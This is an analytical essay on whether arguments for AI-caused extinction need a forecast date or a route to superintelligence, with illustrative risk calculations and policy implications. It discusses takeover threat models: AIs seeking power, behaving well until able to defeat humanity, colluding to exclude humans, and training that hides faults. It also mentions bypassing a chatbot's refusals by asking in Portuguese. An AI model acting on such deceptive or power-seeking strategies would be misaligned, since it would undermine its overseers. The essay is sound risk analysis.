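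The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The introduction mentions the coming decade, but as the stated goal of leading AI companies, not as the signatories' forecast. The statement does not describe how superintelligence might arrive.

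### Warnings that do give a date or a route

Some people who warn about AI are far more specific. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the date his first premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people could afford to build AIs capable enough to be dangerous. He then estimated the chance of each further step, assuming the earlier ones:

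- People have strong incentives to build such AIs (80 per cent).
- Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 per cent).
- Some of them seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent).
- They end up disempowering all of humanity (40 per cent).
- That counts as an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying all six of Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 per cent by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. If a reader is certain that such AIs will be possible by then, replacing the 65 per cent with 100 raises the result from 5 to about 8 per cent. Carlsmith does not specify the route, however.

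Cotra chose one route in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a single model with human feedback on a very wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research. She stated her assumptions that this method could produce such a model, that companies would race ahead, and that they would make only basic efforts at safety. She thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years. *AI 2027* gives both dates and a route, and Bostrom compared several routes in *Superintelligence*.

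| Text | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|
| *There's No Fire Alarm* (2017) | Argued to be unknowable in advance | Absent |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Argued: 65% chance that dangerous AI is feasible by 2070 | Left open |
| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Absent | Assumed, including fast gains |
| Cotra's essay (2022) | Stated: plausibly within 15 to 30 years | Stated as an assumption |
| Center for AI Safety statement (2023) | Absent | Absent |
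| *AI 2027* (2025) | Argued | Argued |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Refused, with reasons | Briefly described, and assumed in the story |
| Its online supplement | Refused, with more reasons | Argued from analogies |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Companies' goal of the coming decade | Absent |

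## Whether the extinction argument needs a date or a route

People who warn about extinction often make two claims together. The conditional claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. The unconditional claim is that AI will probably kill everyone soon. The conditional claim could be true even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, while the unconditional claim also requires one to arrive soon.

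The extinction argument needs a date only if it claims that superintelligence will be built and cause human extinction, not just that it would do so if built. Either version may need a route, because some ways of reaching superintelligence could be much more dangerous than others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly for the conditional version, but when they ask governments to halt AI development immediately, they rely on something close to the claim that it will happen.

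### Reasons for leaving them out

Yudkowsky and Soares give some reasons for saying so little about date and route, and their readers have inferred others.

| Reason | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The claim is conditional | The book's own wording |
| It is easier to predict that superintelligence will arrive than when | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Many routes lead to the same end | Yudkowsky and Soares |
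| Past dates have been wrong | Yudkowsky and Soares, about other forecasters; critics, about Yudkowsky |
| People disagree about what AGI means | Yudkowsky and Soares, for avoiding the word; a reviewer, for the lack of forecasts |
| Companies say they are building it | Yudkowsky and Soares, for expecting it; an inference, as a reason to skip the route |
| Details could help builders | An inference |
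| General readers want a short, clear case | Inferred by reviewers |

Because the extinction argument makes a conditional claim, it doesn't need a date, but it does need a route to superintelligence unless all the likely routes are about equally deadly.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites a 1903 New York Times article to show how badly people judge timing. The article suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. This is a good warning against confident late dates, but weaker support for the idea that arrival is easy to predict, because flying machines did arrive. Fusion power is physically possible too, but after some seventy years of work no fusion plant sells electricity.

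*Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the book's claim that the many ways the future could go "all lead to the same place". Mowshowitz's comparison with chess supports this claim but assumes that the AI is an opponent. The route to superintelligence could greatly affect whether developers have learned to give it the right aims by the time it arrives.

Yudkowsky's early dates were wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, writes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, traced the phrase to something Yudkowsky wrote in 1999, when he was about twenty. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as the latest date for the technology to arrive and expected extinction to follow by default. Garfinkel also quotes a 2001 prediction that an AI built by Yudkowsky's small team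 would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

These failures are a reason to distrust his dates, and he may have stopped giving dates because of them, though that is a guess about his motives. They are less relevant to the conditional claim. Nanotechnology of the kind he feared still doesn't exist, so nobody has found out whether it would be fatal. A conditional warning can't be refuted or earn a good record until its condition is met. Shariatmadari points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

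Kraus connects the lack of forecasts to the book's vocabulary. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term "AGI" because people disagree so much about its meaning, and therefore spend little time on when it will appear. Forecasters can solve that problem simply by defining a milestone and predicting when it will be reached, as the AI Futures Project does. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence, so the ambiguity of "AGI" doesn't stop them from predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

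Company plans and spending are decent evidence that people will try to build superintelligence. But they reveal little about how much is still missing, so they won't change the mind of a reader who thinks language models are a dead end.

The worry about helping builders is reasonable for detailed technical methods, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report. The worry is much less convincing for the general question of whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Economists and forecasters already discuss that in public, and a few pages on it in a popular book would hardly have helped an AI lab.

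The remaining possible reason for leaving out the route is brevity. Alexander's *Book Review* reports that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully hedged messages and might respond to a clear one. The book is only 233 pages long, according to *Book Review* in the newsletter Transformer. Collier accepts that a popular book needn't debate its critics, but thinks it should at least defend its own premises. She has a point, since the book spends three chapters on the story of Sable and had room for a few pages on the route.

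### Calculating the risk

The conditional and unconditional claims fit into one formula. The risk of extinction from a superintelligence that arrives before a given date is a sum over all routes. Each route contributes the probability that superintelligence arrives that way before the date, multiplied by the probability that it then causes extinction. The extinction itself might come after the date.

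For simplicity, this example includes only two routes to superintelligence, similar to a distinction that Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* makes. On the gradual route, AIs surpass people in one ability after another. On the abrupt route, an intelligence explosion begins at a definite point, and people who have lost control by then can't regain it. The numbers below are invented.

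| Route | Share of cases in which someone builds superintelligence | Risk of extinction on that route | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Gradual | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Both | 1.0 | | 0.41 |

If someone builds superintelligence, the risk of extinction is therefore 41 per cent. A forecaster who sees a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2035 gets a risk of 0.2 × 0.41, or about 8 per cent. One who sees a 70 per cent chance gets about 29 per cent. They agree about how dangerous superintelligence is, but the second would sound far more alarmed.

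This assumes that the mix of routes is the same for early and late arrivals, which it may not be. An intelligence explosion is one of the main reasons to expect superintelligence early. Suppose the 20 per cent chance by 2035 consists of 15 points for the abrupt route and 5 for the gradual one. The risk is then 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 14.5 per cent instead of 8, so a forecaster can't safely estimate the date and the danger separately and then multiply them.

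The route also changes the conditional risk. Raising the weight on the abrupt route from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the risk from 41 to 69 per cent. But near-certainty is hard to reach this way. Even if the abrupt route carried a 99 per cent risk, someone who thought the gradual route carried a 20 per cent risk would need to be about 95 per cent sure of the abrupt one to get an overall risk of 95 per cent.

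Few people who have studied self-improvement are that sure. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls its speed one of the biggest unknowns in his model and doubts that anyone else knows it either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without such a rapid decrease.

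Yudkowsky and Soares can also reach near-certainty by denying that the gradual route is much safer. If the risk is 99 per cent on the sudden route and 94 per cent on the gradual one, it hardly matters which one the world takes. They can then leave the route unstated, but they have to show that a gradual approach would leave people almost as helpless as a sudden one.

### Whether the case needs a fast takeoff

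Older arguments about AI risk often involved an extremely fast intelligence explosion in a single "seed AI", as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case no longer depends on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the AI alignment researcher Max Harms sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that AIs could have alien aims and a use for power no matter how slowly they improved. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their story so that Sable, its fictional AI, doesn't improve itself much until people have lost control, to show that their argument works without an explosion.

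Some of the premises depend more on the route than others. The premise that has caused the most confusion is that humanity gets only one attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky explains that he means that nobody is left to try again after a bad enough failure. He doesn't mean that an AI would win instantly, or that people can learn nothing beforehand.

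His examples are of people who had prepared. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct mistakes. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact and could not correct the error. France spent years fortifying its borders before the German invasion of 1940. The invaders arrived continuously, one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

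In this sense the premise holds on any route. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers learn a lot about deflecting it from earlier space missions, but they still get only one try. How hard it is to succeed on that try depends on the route.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI passes through ten generations, each able to destroy humanity if its aims are wrong. People then need ten successes in a row. If every generation carries a 20 per cent risk, the total risk is 89 per cent, about the same as on the abrupt route in the table. If lessons from each generation keep the risk from the next down to 2.2 per cent, the total is 20 per cent. Gradual progress therefore helps only if what people learn from one generation still works on the next.

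Yudkowsky thinks most of what people learn from making weak AIs safe won't carry over to AIs that could defeat humanity. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending him ten, because a clever thief would return the ten. An AI that can't yet defeat humanity has a similar reason to behave well, and at some point it may become able to win, whether progress is fast or slow. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* adds a problem that applies even to weak AIs. Training with human feedback rewards whatever people approve of, including faults they have overlooked, so repeated rounds of training can hide problems instead of removing them.

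These arguments show that some lessons will fail, but not how many. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objects that the dispute is about how much learning carries over, which the essay doesn't establish. The commenter adds that most of the hope lies in handing safety research to AIs. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* describes that plan. Researchers experiment on the strongest available systems until they can build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level. That AI then aligns a more intelligent successor, which aligns the next one. The plan needs these intermediate stages to last long enough to be useful, and an abrupt route might skip them.

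Collier also doubts that AIs become able to take over the world at a single level of intelligence. In her comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says there may be a wide range in which AIs exceed human experts but still can't take over. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover scenarios would probably need many slow experiments. If so, people might see several takeover attempts fail. Harms replies that watching a weaker AI fail is useful, but doesn't give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

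The extinction argument depends less on a single AI winning than critics often assume. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book's supplement that it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate, and the book itself allows for thousands of superhuman AIs. Yudkowsky argues that several superintelligences with the wrong aims would bargain with one another and leave humans out of the deal. If so, the number of AIs would not matter as long as none of them was on humanity's side. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. A gradual route to superintelligence should help, because it leaves more time to test which AIs will report on others.

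### "Might" and "must"

Collier's rejoinder narrows the disagreement. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects that the book tries to prove every current plan *must* fail when its arguments only show that these plans *might*. She thinks the stronger claim requires a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it.

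A defender of the book denies that Sable represents such a break, arguing that its abilities come from three plausible technical advances and that real models have made comparable jumps, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Collier asks why, if Sable is just a stronger version of earlier models, nothing learned from those models would help to contain it. The defender responds with examples of past surprises, such as chatbots that companies had trained in English to refuse drug recipes. In 2024, users could still get around that training by asking in Portuguese. This shows that safety measures can fail in new conditions, but not that they always will. Someone on the defender's side of the thread agrees that the book doesn't establish certainty.

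The philosopher William MacAskill puts numbers on the same issue. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example between 1 and 40 per cent. His best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger intelligence explosions, and thinks this estimate may explain much of why some colleagues are more worried than he is.

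MacAskill's doubts about how likely the abrupt route is can't explain all of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. He has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent. If we use the top of that range, treat full automation as certain, and put the chance of a very large explosion at 15 per cent, such explosions would lead to catastrophe only about two thirds of the time, even if they accounted for all the risk. So he also thinks the abrupt route is more survivable than they do.

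MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that safety work will be insufficient, even with help from advanced AIs and extra time. One reply is to ask how anyone can be confident that it will be *sufficient*. That is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't support the claim that extinction is nearly certain. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research similarly says that weaker claims, such as that governments should take the danger seriously and be able to slow AI down, matter most for decisions. He thinks the book centres on a much stronger claim and doesn't justify it.

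The argument that superintelligence is seriously dangerous therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff. Arguing that extinction is nearly certain requires either great confidence that superintelligence will arrive abruptly or much better evidence that, if it arrives gradually, lessons from earlier systems won't carry over to later ones.

### What governments can decide without a date

In the worked example, a measure that halves the risk on both routes lowers the total risk by about 4 percentage points if superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, and by about 14 points if the chance is 70 per cent. Cheap measures, such as better security at AI companies, outside inspections and rules for reporting accidents, are worth taking in both cases.

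MacAskill thinks that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. According to a summary quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider building the ability to stop later an insufficient but worthwhile first step. MacAskill can agree with them on this step even though their estimates of the risk differ.

An immediate worldwide halt is different, because the date matters a great deal to that decision, even if nobody can know it. If superintelligence couldn't arrive before 2100, a halt now would achieve little more than a halt in 2060, and people would lose decades of benefits from better AI. The supplement answers that there may never be a clearer warning, so people have to act under uncertainty or they won't act at all.

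That answer is strongest for measures that take a long time to prepare. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and enforce, governments that wait until superintelligence is clearly two years away will be three years late. Ord, who gives very wide ranges for arrival, says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He also thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible. But his uncertainty is also some reason to make slow investments, such as training a new generation of safety researchers over fifteen years, which makes sense only if there is a real chance that superintelligence arrives late.

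### What depends on the route

If superintelligence arrives gradually, governments can pass a rule, see what goes wrong and revise it, but if it arrives abruptly, they would have to use whatever they had prepared. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an abrupt arrival would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so some of the work has to happen in advance.

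Limits on chips depend even more on the route. If superintelligence requires enormous training runs, inspectors can look for enormous data centres, and a limit might hold for decades. If it requires better algorithms, the same limit gets weaker every year. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the proposed threshold of eight advanced chips would have to fall below three after one year and below one after two to allow the same effective compute. The limit can therefore last only if efficiency research also slows, which the proposed ban on publishing it might achieve.

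Collier says that the low threshold follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that a self-improving AI would make the amount of hardware largely irrelevant. In its extreme form, that belief would undermine the policy, since inspectors could never find every small group of chips. The reason they give themselves, that nobody knows how much hardware is dangerous, fits the policy better.

She also says such monitoring would wreck the world economy. Harms questions this, because eight of the chips cost more than $200,000, so few private owners would notice, and existing chatbots could keep running. He is probably right about monitoring alone, though a sudden halt to new models would hurt the companies and lenders paying for data centres.

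MacAskill leans, with many doubts, towards thinking that going somewhat faster now is mildly good. An earlier intelligence explosion would start with fewer chips, so software couldn't improve as far before running short of compute, and society would start paying attention sooner. He says that how the explosion happens and how people govern it matter much more than its timing. A commenter objects that a slow explosion that began early could gather speed before anyone had worked on alignment.

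If MacAskill is right about chips, it matters what a pause covers. If governments stopped the training of new models for ten years but let chip factories keep running, companies would have far more hardware when training resumed than they have now, and an explosion in software could go further before it ran short of compute. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid this but would need the cooperation of many more companies and countries.
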